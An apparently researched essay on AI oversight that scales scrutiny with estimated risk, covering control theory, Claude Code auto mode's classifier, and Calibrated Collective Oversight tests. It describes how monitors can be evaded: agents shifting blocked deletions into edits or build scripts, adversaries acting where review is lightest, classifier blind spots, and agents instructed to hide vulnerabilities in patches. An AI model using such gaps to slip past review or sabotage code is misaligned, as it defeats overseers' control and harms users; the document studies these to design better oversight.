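# Stability and failure of AI oversight that scales scrutiny with estimated risk

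## How oversight that adapts to risk works

Risk-adaptive oversight checks the actions of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) more strictly when the estimated risk is higher. For example, a coding agent's edits to a programmer's files go through immediately, but when the agent tries to delete a file, a second model reads the command before it runs and either allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode roughly follows this pattern, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The case for this approach is that edits are frequent and mostly easy to undo, while deletions are rare and sometimes permanent.

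Lawmakers and expert bodies call for oversight that adapts to risk. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, autonomy and context of use, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents now run chains of actions too long for a person to approve each step, so human decisions have to come at selected points, which should be chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

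Writers use "control" and "oversight" in different ways. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during an action, and "oversight" for after-the-fact review and for policy. By these definitions, the model that blocks a deletion exercises control, though many other writers on agents would call it an overseer. Engineers use "control" in an older sense, to mean running a system with algorithms and feedback, and control theory explains when a scheme like this one stabilizes.

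### The parts of the loop

The agent proposes an action, and the overseer, which may be a person, a model or a fixed rule, can review and block it. The overseer cannot check every action closely, so it uses a measurable quantity, called the scheduling signal, to decide how strict each check will be. For the coding agent, the signal is the type of command; elsewhere it might be the agent's record over the past month. The overseer uses the signal to estimate how likely or how severe a harmful action currently is. This risk estimate determines the scrutiny level, which in the simplest model is the share of actions the overseer reviews. There are three possible outcomes: the action does no harm, the overseer stops it, or it causes harm.

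*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes this chain for a coding agent. Each action gets a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run, and all others go to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold raises the scrutiny level. Turan adds that the reviewer becomes less reliable as requests pile up, so the threshold affects the quality of the review as well as its quantity. Turan simulated this fatigue and did not measure it in people, so the size of the effect is unknown.

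### How much harm gets through

Let p be the share of the agent's actions that are harmful, s the share that the overseer reviews, and c the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions under review that the reviewer stops. A harmful action can get through in two ways. Either it escapes review, with probability 1 - s, or the reviewer sees it and misses it, with probability s(1 - c). These add up to 1 - sc, so the rate of harm that gets through is

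p(1 - sc).

Suppose the coding agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 900 edits and 100 deletions, and two of the edits and eight of the deletions are harmful. The reviewer has time to review 100 actions a day and catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. If the reviewer picks actions at random, s is 0.1, and on average 10 × (1 - 0.1 × 0.8) = 9.2 harmful actions a day get through. If the reviewer instead checks every deletion and no edits, the formula applies to each class separately, with s equal to 1 for deletions and 0 for edits. On average, 1.6 harmful deletions and both harmful edits then get through, a total of 3.6 a day for the same number of reviews. Reviewing all 1,000 actions would lower the average to 2 but take ten times as many reviews.

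The numbers are invented, and the saving depends entirely on how well the type of command predicts harm. If harmful actions were as common among edits as among deletions, targeting review by command type would save nothing. The formula also treats all harms as equally severe, whereas a fuller version would weight each class by the severity of its harm. It also leaves out the time spent on review and the harm done by blocking harmless work.

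It also makes the more doubtful assumption that p, s and c are independent. If the reviewer gets tired, c falls as s rises, and if the agent responds to being watched, p depends on s. Most of the disagreement over risk-adaptive oversight is about how strong these links are.

### Scrutiny set by context and scrutiny set by incidents

In a context-set design, the level of scrutiny depends on what the action is and where the agent takes it, both of which the overseer can know before anything runs. The simplest example is setting different levels for edits and deletions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives a more fine-grained example, in which an agent calls a credit-scoring model and oversight tightens when the score is close to the decision threshold, because live data show that a wrong result has become more likely.

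In an incident-set design, the overseer reviews more after harm gets through and less after a month without harm. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends both designs under a single principle, asking deployers to match intervention to the risk of each action and developers to use performance data in deciding when to relax approval requirements. Products also combine the two designs. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row.

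Only the incident-set design is a feedback system from the start. In the introduction to *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) define feedback as a connection of two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. The incident-set design fits this definition because scrutiny affects how much harm gets through, and that harm affects scrutiny. In the context-set design, the type of command selects the check, but the check does not yet affect the type of command. Engineers call this arrangement open loop, or feedforward when it acts on a disturbance measured in advance.

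Feedback can correct only after an error, and in oversight the error is harm, so a rule that sets scrutiny from past incidents cannot prevent the first irreversible deletion. Feedforward can act in time, but as Åström and Murray point out, it needs a good model of the process; without one, the correction is the wrong size or comes at the wrong time. A table that rates deletions as dangerous and edits as safe is a crude model of this kind.

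The influence also runs one way only as long as scrutiny cannot affect the signal. Suppose the overseer blocks a deletion. The agent still has a task to finish, so it may empty the file instead, which counts as an edit, or put the deletion into a build script that runs later. It can do this without any hostile aim, just by continuing to try to finish the task. If six of the eight harmful deletions turn into edits, then eight harmful edits pass without review and the reviewer misses 0.4 harmful deletions. That makes 8.4 harmful actions a day instead of 3.6, under the same table and with fewer deletions to review. Scrutiny now changes the mix of actions that determines the level of scrutiny, so the feedforward system has become a feedback loop that nobody designed.

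### Gain, delay, integrators and saturation

Most of the analysis of such loops relies on four ideas from feedback engineering, and a simple rule that sets scrutiny by the number of incidents is enough to explain them. Suppose the coding agent's overseer reviews actions at random, tolerates four harmful actions a day, and each evening resets the share of actions it reviews according to how far the day's count was from four.

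Gain is how much the scrutiny level changes for a given change in the risk estimate, which here is the day's count of harmful actions that get through. Suppose the target is four, and six get through when half of all actions are reviewed. With a gain of five percentage points for each harmful action above or below the target, the reviewed share rises to 60% the next day, then to 66%, and gradually approaches 75%, where the count is four. With a gain of thirty points, the share jumps to 100%, falls to 40% because only two harmful actions got through, then returns to 100% and keeps alternating. Simple thermostats, which switch the heating fully on or fully off, behave similarly. Åström and Murray attribute the resulting temperature swings to overreaction, because a tiny error moves the heater across its whole range.

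Delay makes overreaction more likely. Radiators keep giving off heat after the thermostat turns them off, so a good thermostat turns them off a little before the room reaches the chosen temperature. An overseer's delays can be far longer. A deleted backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and a rule that waits for the incident report then tightens scrutiny in response to what the agent was doing weeks earlier.

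An integrator is a part of a rule that adds up past errors and acts on the total. A car's cruise control uses one to hold its speed on hills. If the throttle depended only on the current shortfall in speed, the car would climb slightly too slowly, because some shortfall would have to remain to hold the throttle open. The integrator keeps adding up the shortfall and opening the throttle until the shortfall is gone. The overseer's evening adjustment is also an integrator, because the share under review today is the starting share plus every correction since.

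A response saturates when it reaches its limit. A throttle can open only so far, and an overseer can review at most every action, or as many as its staff have time for. *PID Control* (2020), a chapter in the later edition of the textbook, explains that saturation breaks the feedback loop because the output stays at its limit regardless of the measurements. Meanwhile, an integrator keeps adding up the error, which engineers call windup. The chapter simulates a car that meets a hill so steep that the throttle saturates. The car regains its set speed about twenty seconds after reaching the hill, but the accumulated error still holds the throttle wide open, and the car runs too fast until roughly fifteen seconds after that.

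The opposite case is more worrying for oversight. During a long quiet period, the total can keep falling even though review is already at its minimum. When harm then appears, the total has to make up all of that decline before scrutiny begins to rise.

### The autopilot and its table of settings

Gain scheduling means switching or blending between controller settings according to a measured signal, and it was first used in aircraft. An autopilot steers by moving hinged surfaces on the wings and tail, and the effect of a given movement depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air. A gain that suits slow flight at high altitude may cause violent motion in fast flight near the ground. Hamilton, Galvão Wall and colleagues (2020), in *Hypersurface normalised gain-scheduled controller for a non-linear 6-DOF fast jet*, date gain scheduling in autopilots to the end of the Second World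 War and describe it as open-loop adaptive control, usually based on altitude and Mach number (speed relative to that of sound).

*Gain Scheduling and Adaptation* (Richter, 2012) describes how engineers use gain scheduling to control jet engines. They design a controller for each of many combinations of altitude and Mach number and store the gains in a look-up table. The engine's computer then interpolates between the entries during flight. Context-set oversight has the same form, with types of action in place of flight conditions and scrutiny levels in place of gains.

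Engine designers often schedule on fan speed as well, which the controller itself changes. Richter warns that this adds a second feedback loop, which can destabilise the main one unless the designer takes care. The customary precaution is a filter that lets only slow changes in fan speed reach the table. Not every such loop causes trouble. Hamilton and colleagues report that in tests on a model of the F-16 fighter, scheduling on angle of attack, which changes quickly with the aircraft's own motion, produced no large instability, whereas scheduling on pitch rate alone gave an unacceptable response. Designers should therefore analyse the extra loop. It is easy to overlook because a design can behave well at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the setting varies quickly, as Bernhardsson and Åström show in *Gain Scheduling*.

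The comparison with aircraft understates the difficulty of oversight because an agent, unlike the atmosphere, may have a stake in which row of the table is used. So may an attacker who plants instructions in a file that the agent will open.

### Three positions and five questions

One position is that scrutiny should rise and fall with the best current estimate of risk, because review is scarce and should go where the expected harm is greatest. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a system by Pan and Hou that distributes computing resources and review intensity across tasks in this way. A second position is that an automatic rule with a proven limit on harm should make the adjustment. The rule in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalises an agent for departing from a baseline action, and tunes the strength of the penalty to keep undesirable outcomes at or below a chosen rate.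 A third position is that scrutiny should rise automatically, but that lowering it should require a human decision or stop at a minimum level of review. *CENTRY* also summarises a related cautious principle from Marín and Chaudhary, which allows an action only with a safety margin over the estimated limit on unobserved risk.

Five questions divide these positions:

- Does a stricter setting catch more harm? All three assume that turning scrutiny up helps, and if the catch rate falls fast enough as reviews pile up, it does not.
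- Can changing the scrutiny level make the system unstable? Letting scrutiny fall as freely as it rises permits swings that a restriction on lowering it would damp, at the price of more review.
- What should the rule remember? A rule with a proven limit needs some record of past harm, and that same record can delay its response.
- When does the risk estimate mislead the overseer? Following the estimate is only as good as the estimate, and the overseer may learn little about actions it did not review.
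- Can the agent influence or detect the scrutiny level? If it can, harmful actions may move to wherever checking is lightest.

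## The case for letting scrutiny follow estimated risk

The main argument for scaling scrutiny with estimated risk is that when an overseer can review only some of an agent's actions, reviewing one that is unlikely to do harm can leave a riskier one unchecked. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a policy of this kind, in which lower-risk tasks run with less supervision while high-risk or low-confidence actions may need a person's approval. The paper illustrates the policy with an email agent for customer service but does not test it.

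### Getting the most from a fixed number of reviews

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 1,000 belong to a risky class, in which 2% do harm, and 9,000 belong to a safe class, in which 0.1% do. That makes 20 harmful actions in the risky class and 9 in the safe class. The overseer has time to review 2,000 actions. Assume for now that a review always catches a harmful action.

If the overseer picks actions at random, it catches on average 20% of the harmful actions, or 5.8 of the 29. If it targets the risky class, it uses 1,000 reviews to check every action there and spreads the other 1,000 over the safe class, where they cover one action in nine. It then catches all 20 harmful actions in the risky class and, on average, one of the nine in the safe class, which is 72% of the total with the same number of reviews.

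Targeting wins because a review in the risky class catches 0.02 harmful actions on average and a review in the safe class catches 0.001. Moving a review from the safe class to the risky one therefore gains something until there are no risky actions left to review. With more classes, and with reviews that are imperfect and differ in length, the overseer should rank the classes by

p × c × v / t,

where p and c are the harmful share and the catch rate within the class, v is the damage a harmful action does and t is the time a review takes. It then works down the ranking until its time runs out. The v matters a good deal. If a harmful action in the "safe" class did twenty times the damage of one in the risky class, the two classes would tie and targeting would gain nothing.

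The labels can also be wrong. Suppose half of the risky actions are labelled "safe". The overseer reviews the 500 actions still labelled risky and catches 10 harmful ones. It spends its other 1,500 reviews on the remaining 9,500 actions, which now include 19 harmful ones, and catches three, for a total of 13 out of 29, or about 45%. This kind of mistake does limited damage, because even if every risky action were labelled safe, the overseer would be sampling all actions at random and would still catch 20% of the harmful ones.

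An adversary who knows the labels can make targeting perform worse than random sampling. If all the harmful actions are in the safe class, targeting catches one in nine, or 11%, while random sampling still catches 20%. The two methods perform equally when the safe class holds 90% of the harm, which is also its share of the actions. In the original example it holds 31%. Targeting can therefore tolerate large errors in the risk estimates when harm comes from ordinary mistakes, but it may not tolerate any when an opponent can choose where to act.

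### Why strict proportionality wastes effort

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that, in one natural model, scrutiny proportional to estimated risk is no better than ignoring the risk estimates altogether. Proportional scrutiny, which many people would expect from a policy of following risk, gives something twenty times as dangerous twenty times the checks.

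Press's subject was airport screening. A population of N people contains one malfeasor, and the screeners know the probability p_j that person j is the one. At each step they pick someone at random, choosing person j with probability q_j, and they keep no record of whom they have already cleared. If person j is the malfeasor, the search takes 1/q_j screenings on average. The expected length of the whole search is therefore the sum over everyone of

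p_j / q_j.

The screeners want to minimize this sum, and the q_j must add up to 1. At the best allocation, moving a little sampling from one person to another makes no difference to the sum, so p_j / q_j² must be the same for everyone. This means q_j must be proportional to the square root of p_j. Scientific American's *Face Value* gives an example in which a traveller nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings.

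Under strict proportionality, q_j equals p_j, so every term in the sum is 1 and the search takes N screenings on average. Under uniform sampling, q_j is 1/N for everyone, and the sum is again N. The proportional rule does no better than uniform sampling because it repeatedly screens the same high-probability but innocent people.

In the earlier example with two classes, each of 1,000 people is twenty times as likely to be the malfeasor as each of the other 9,000. Uniform sampling takes 10,000 screenings on average. Proportional sampling has the same average, because it takes 1,450 screenings if the malfeasor is in the risky group but 29,000 if not. The square-root rule picks each risky person about 4.5 times as often as each of the others. It takes about 3,000 screenings in the first case and 13,500 in the second, for an average of roughly 6,260.

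This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the overseer reviewed every risky action and only a ninth of the safe ones, because the settings differ. Each action there came up once and one review settled it, whereas in Press's model the same people keep coming back and the checkpoint keeps no record of who has been screened. Press also considers screeners who can sort the whole population by probability and check each person once, starting with the most suspicious. They would need about 2,050 screenings in the two-class example. An overseer that holds a queue of an agent's proposed commands can do much the same, so ranking by probability is the better guide for individual commands.

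The square-root rule suits random checks on things that persist. A company with several hundred long-running agents, for example, might audit a few at random each day, regardless of which it audited last week. It could do better by keeping a record of past audits, although a clean audit loses value once someone changes the agent's instructions or the model behind it.

Press also covers reviewers who may fail to recognise the malfeasor. If each look succeeds with probability c_j, the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of p_j / c_j, so people who are harder to recognise get more looks. In the ranking for single actions, a low catch rate instead moves a class down the list. The rules differ because a search that continues until it finds its target has to return to the hard cases, whereas an overseer with one chance at each action gains more from reviews that are likely to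 succeed.

Press's rule also gives everyone with a nonzero probability some chance of being sampled, because otherwise the search could go on forever. This all assumes that the probabilities are right, and Scientific American points out that accurate ones would be hard to get.

### Scrutiny that depends on the record

In the argument so far, the amount of harm stays the same whatever the overseer does. A second argument for following risk is that the prospect of more scrutiny may change behaviour. Cheng and colleagues would reduce supervision as an agent shows that it is reliable, because they treat its record as evidence about future risk. The economist Winston Harrington's 1988 model of regulation gives a different reason to tie scrutiny to the record, because firms in that model look after their record to avoid future inspections.

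The model offers an explanation for how "relatively high compliance rates might co-exist with low ..." (Raymond, 1999, *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*). A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

A regulator divides firms into two groups. In the lenient group, it inspects 10% of firms each quarter and moves any violators it finds to the strict group without fining them. In the strict group, it inspects 40% of firms each quarter, fines violators 20 units, and returns firms that pass to the lenient group. Complying costs a firm 10 units a quarter.

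A firm in the strict group that thinks only about the current quarter will violate, because it expects to pay 8 units (40% of 20) if it violates and 10 if it complies. A firm that looks further ahead will comply while in the strict group, because violators never leave it. Complying firms wait 2.5 quarters on average for an inspection, at a total cost of 25 units, and then return to the lenient group. There the firm can violate at no cost for ten quarters on average before an inspection sends it back. The full cycle lasts 12.5 quarters and costs 25 units, or 2 units a quarter. This is the firm's cheapest policy, since violating all the time costs 8 units a quarter in the long run and complying all the time costs 10.

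The firm now complies a fifth of the time, even though the expected fine is never large enough to justify it. The regulator inspects the firm in 16% of quarters on average. If the regulator inspected every firm at that rate with the same fine of 20 units, the expected fine would be 3.2 units and no firm would comply. Economists call this extra deterrence "enforcement leverage."

The leverage works only if the firm can leave the strict group by complying. If the strict group were permanent, complying there would cost the firm 10 units a quarter and violating would cost 8, so it would always violate. This is an argument against making scrutiny very hard to lower. But the example also raises a problem for relaxing scrutiny after good behaviour, because the firm complies only to get back to the group where it can violate.

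In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had participants move between two inspection groups depending on whether inspections had found them complying. Compliance changed less sharply than Harrington's model predicts, and a simple model of limited rationality accounted for the difference. Raymond raised a theoretical objection that Harrington's results rely heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and may not hold without them.

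The most substantial evidence comes from American air-pollution enforcement. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses data on 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. The Environmental Protection Agency classifies each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator, and inspections and fines increase as its status worsens. A plant can leave high priority status only by resolving all its outstanding violations. Plants made large investments in pollution control in 4.9% of the quarters they spent as regular violators and 17.5% of those as high priority violators. This difference fits the deterrence argument, but it could also mean that the worst violators had the most to fix.

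To separate the two, Blundell and colleagues estimated a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and status it expects later. They then simulated a policy that fined all violators equally within each region, industry and category of expected harm. With total fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164%, from about $1.5 million to $4.0 million per plant per quarter, and the share of plants with high priority status rose from 1.4% to 31%. Keeping pollution damage at its original level instead required raising fines by 519%. Allowing plants to differ in their costs increased the estimated benefit of escalation, which partly answers Raymond.

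These results are weaker evidence about scrutiny than the paper's title suggests. The simulations equalised fines and removed the cost of high priority status, but they left inspection rates tied to status because the data could not show what inspectors would find under a different inspection policy. The 164% therefore estimates the effect of escalating penalties when inspections already escalate. It is also imprecise, with a standard error of $1.2 million on the $4.0 million figure. More escalation might not help much either, since doubling the fines for high priority violators reduced pollution damage by only about 3%.

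Deterrence can work on an AI agent only if the agent expects closer review after a violation and changes its behaviour to avoid that review. A coding agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones seems unlikely to do this. Deterrence is more likely to work on the company that builds or deploys the agent. Like a refinery, the company can plan years ahead and has a reason to avoid closer review, which slows its product.

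### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is based on the first argument, about scarce attention. It mostly sets scrutiny by the type of action, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers.

The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, and commands that the user has approved in advance. These run without review. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run any Python command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip review. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project, which also run without review because version control keeps a history that the user can check afterwards. However, Anthropic's current version sends edits to some protected files for review.

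Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, falls into the third tier, where a second model, the classifier, decides whether the action may run. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.

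The second, more careful stage is there to reduce false alarms, and it can only release actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and found that the first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also led the classifier to miss more of the actions it should have blocked. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. Both figures are rough because there were so few cases, but they show that extra review effort can go into letting more actions through.

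#### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file might contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate check scans that output before the agent reads it.

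Leaving out the agent's messages and the tool output makes the classifier harder to manipulate but gives it less information. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic accepted that limitation to protect the classifier against planted instructions. When it tried including the messages and output, the classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

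Some risks depend on facts that aren't in the command or the conversation. Sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public. The command "git reset --hard" discards uncommitted changes, which does no damage if there are none. A rule based only on the type of command has to treat the safe and risky cases alike.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more of this context. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now takes into account whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination. Claude Code also runs "git status" before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and shows the classifier whether there is any to lose.

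The classifier partly guesses whether a repository is public or private. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* explains that it assumes a repository is private unless the host and name, or something it can read in the conversation, indicate otherwise. When Claude Code sends the classifier's requests itself, it removes tool output to protect the classifier from hostile text, and this also removes the result of any command that looks up the repository's visibility. The user can still supply that information by saying that the repository is public.

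There is some evidence that the added context helped. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. When Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen, it caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

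#### Anthropic's reasons for auto mode

Anthropic argues that asking users about everything wears out the attention that this kind of oversight depends on. It reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. It concludes that many people click through permission requests out of habit. The 97% figure is weak evidence for this on its own, because most requests are probably harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them. Anthropic also cites a trial in which its classifier stopped dangerous commands far more often than human reviewers did.

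The company's other reason is productivity. By its own count, auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic gives no details of the comparison, and if users chose auto mode themselves, they may already have been more productive. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That is good for users if the missing interruptions were unnecessary, but the figure doesn't show whether they were.

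Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed still adjust scrutiny by hand. An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each of the agent's tool calls when a session touches live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic similarly recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

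## The case for an automatic rule with a proven limit on harm

When scrutiny scales with estimated risk, reviewers focus on the actions that look worst, but the overseer still does not know how much harm will get through in total, because that depends on how accurate the estimates are. The overseer could instead choose a tolerable rate of harm, count the harm that occurs, and use a fixed rule to tighten or relax scrutiny to keep the rate at or below that target. With the right kind of rule, the overseer can rely on a mathematical proof of that limit instead of trusting the risk estimates, although the proof depends on assumptions of its own.

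In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the theory for machines that must act on unreliable predictions, such as a robot crossing a crowded walkway. A single number sets the robot's behaviour, which can range from heading straight for its goal to keeping well away from everyone. After each step, the number moves towards caution if the outcome was bad and towards boldness if it was good. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, applies this idea to AI agents in a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO).

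### Weighing an action against the overseers' concerns

In CCO, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility score, U. One candidate is always the baseline, a cautious action such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which may be much weaker models than the agent, then score every candidate. To find the penalty Δ for an action, the system takes the difference between each overseer's score for the action and its score for the baseline, ignores the sign, and adds up the differences. It then carries out the action with the highest value of

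U - λΔ,

and picks the baseline if there is a tie. The number λ sets the strictness. At zero the agent does whatever it prefers, and as λ grows the overseers' concerns count for more.

Suppose a coding agent offers three fixes for a bug: a minimal patch with a utility of 0.2, a moderate patch with 0.5 and a thorough rewrite with 0.9. The minimal patch is the baseline, and three overseers score its safety at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. They score the moderate patch 0.8 each, so its penalty is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. They score the rewrite 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, so its penalty is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The fix with the highest utility minus λ times its penalty wins. When λ is 0.5, the rewrite wins with 0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5. When λ is 1, the moderate patch wins with 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3. When λ is 2, the baseline wins with 0.2, because the moderate patch falls to 0.1 and the rewrite to -0.7.

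The overseers don't have to agree on the best patch or fully understand it, as long as their scores change when a patch departs from the baseline. The penalty comes from attainable utility preservation, a method Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020 to discourage side effects. In that method, the designer fixes λ in advance. Because the penalty ignores the sign of a score change, CCO penalises even a patch that every overseer considers safer than the baseline.

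CCO also does not save review time. Relaxing λ lets the agent do more useful work, but every overseer still scores every candidate.

### An integrator with a target

After the action has run, the system observes its loss, a number from 0 for no harm to 1 for the worst. It then updates λ:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss - α).

Here α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size, which acts as the gain. If η is 0.1 and α is 5%, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. λ therefore ends up where it began if exactly one action in twenty has a loss of 1 and the rest are harmless.

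The rule is an integrator, like cruise control, so it doesn't need an estimate of how dangerous the tasks are or how perceptive the overseers are. If λ is too low, harm exceeds the target and the rule raises λ.

This works only if a high enough λ stops the harm. Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition eventual safety. In CCO's notation, it requires a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or above λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than some safe level, which is itself no higher than α. The K steps allow for delays, such as when a robot cannot change course immediately.

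CCO meets the condition in a single step if the baseline never does harm and every other action has a penalty above zero. The baseline beats another action once λ reaches that action's utility advantage divided by its penalty. In the example, this happens at 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for the moderate patch and 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for the rewrite, so from 1.5 upwards the system always takes the baseline. If there are finitely many possible situations and actions, there is a highest threshold, λ̄, and the loss is zero once λ reaches it.

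Either assumption can fail. If the overseers give a harmful action exactly the same scores as the baseline, its penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it. If they can barely tell the two apart, λ may have to rise a long way before the penalty stops the action. There may also be no harmless baseline. For example, an agent halfway through moving a database might do as much damage by stopping as by continuing. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe option is not guaranteed to exist and that finding one takes knowledge of the field.

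The condition is harder to meet if the rule adjusts the share of actions reviewed instead of λ. Even when the overseer reviews everything, a share p(1 - c) of all actions is harmful and gets through. If 1% of actions are harmful and the reviewer catches 80% of them, that share is 0.2%, so the rule cannot meet a target of 0.1%. If the limit has to hold against an attacker who can make every action harmful, it cannot meet any target below 20%.

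### Deriving the limit

Overman and Bayati state the limit in their Theorem 4.10, and the proof mostly consists of adding up the updates. Let λ₀ be the starting value of λ and H the total loss over the first n actions. Each action adds η(loss - α) to λ, so after n actions

λₙ = λ₀ + η(H - αn).

Rearranging this gives the average loss:

H/n = α + (λₙ - λ₀)/(ηn).

If λ cannot rise forever, the last term shrinks towards zero or below as n grows. And λ cannot rise forever, because only a loss above α raises it, and there are no losses once it reaches λ̄. At most, λ can be just below λ̄ and take one more step up, by no more than η. Replacing λₙ with λ̄ + η gives the theorem:

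H/n ≤ α + ((λ̄ - λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

provided that λ₀ is no higher than λ̄ + η.

In the example, λ̄ is 1.5. If λ starts at zero and η is 0.1, the extra term is 16/n, so the total harm never exceeds 5% of the actions plus 16. The limit on average harm is 21% after 100 actions, 6.6% after 1,000 and about 5.2% after 10,000. Overman and Bayati show that the early excess can occur by constructing a case in which the agent does harm at every step until λ reaches the threshold. With these numbers, that would take sixteen harmful actions in a row. A larger step size or a stricter starting point would shorten this phase.

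The proof holds wherever the tasks come from, even if they change from week to week or an adversary chooses them. Most statistical guarantees are weaker because they hold only if future cases resemble past ones.

However, the theorem limits only a long-run average. A system that does harm in 500 of 10,000 actions meets a 5% target even if all the harm occurs in one week, and a long stretch without harm can lead to such a week because λ falls throughout it. The theorem also treats severity crudely. If every harmful action has a loss of 1, deleting a company's only backup counts the same as leaking a minor log file, and nineteen harmless edits offset either one. The designer could scale the loss by severity, but if the worst disaster has a loss of 1, everyday harms will barely affect the average.

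Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. The theorem also does not guarantee that the system will do useful work, since a system that always takes the baseline satisfies it.

### Tests on code and games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made three attempts at a patch. The shortest attempt, which served as the baseline, had one to four turns, the middle one had five to eight, and the longest had nine to twelve. Attempts with more turns had higher utility. With 50% probability on each task, the researchers secretly instructed the agent to hide a security vulnerability in the patch from the longest attempt.

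Ten overseers, all instances of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch. They received the task, the patch and four random files from the project, but no information about what kinds of vulnerability to expect. After each choice, the system received feedback on whether the chosen patch contained a planted vulnerability and updated λ with a step size of 0.3.

The experiment also kept λ from falling below zero, where the penalty would turn into a reward for departing from the baseline. The theorem's limit still holds with this change, because the restriction can only raise λ.

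| Setting | Tasks with a vulnerable patch chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the shortest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, target 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CCO, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the longest patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of vulnerable patches are close to or below their targets, but the equation for the average loss makes a large overshoot difficult. With 300 tasks and a step size of 0.3, the rate can exceed the target by at most 1/90 of the rise in λ over the run. Poor overseers could therefore achieve similar rates, as long as λ did not have to rise far.

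The quality of the overseers matters more for how much useful work gets done, and CCO improved that only a little. Suppose a system ignored the overseers and took the longest patch on a random 9% of tasks and the shortest on the rest. On average, it would choose a vulnerable patch on 5% of tasks and solve 13.5%. CCO with a 5% target solved 14.3%, or about two more tasks out of 300. At the other targets, CCO solved between one and four more tasks than a random system of this kind with the same rate of vulnerable patches.

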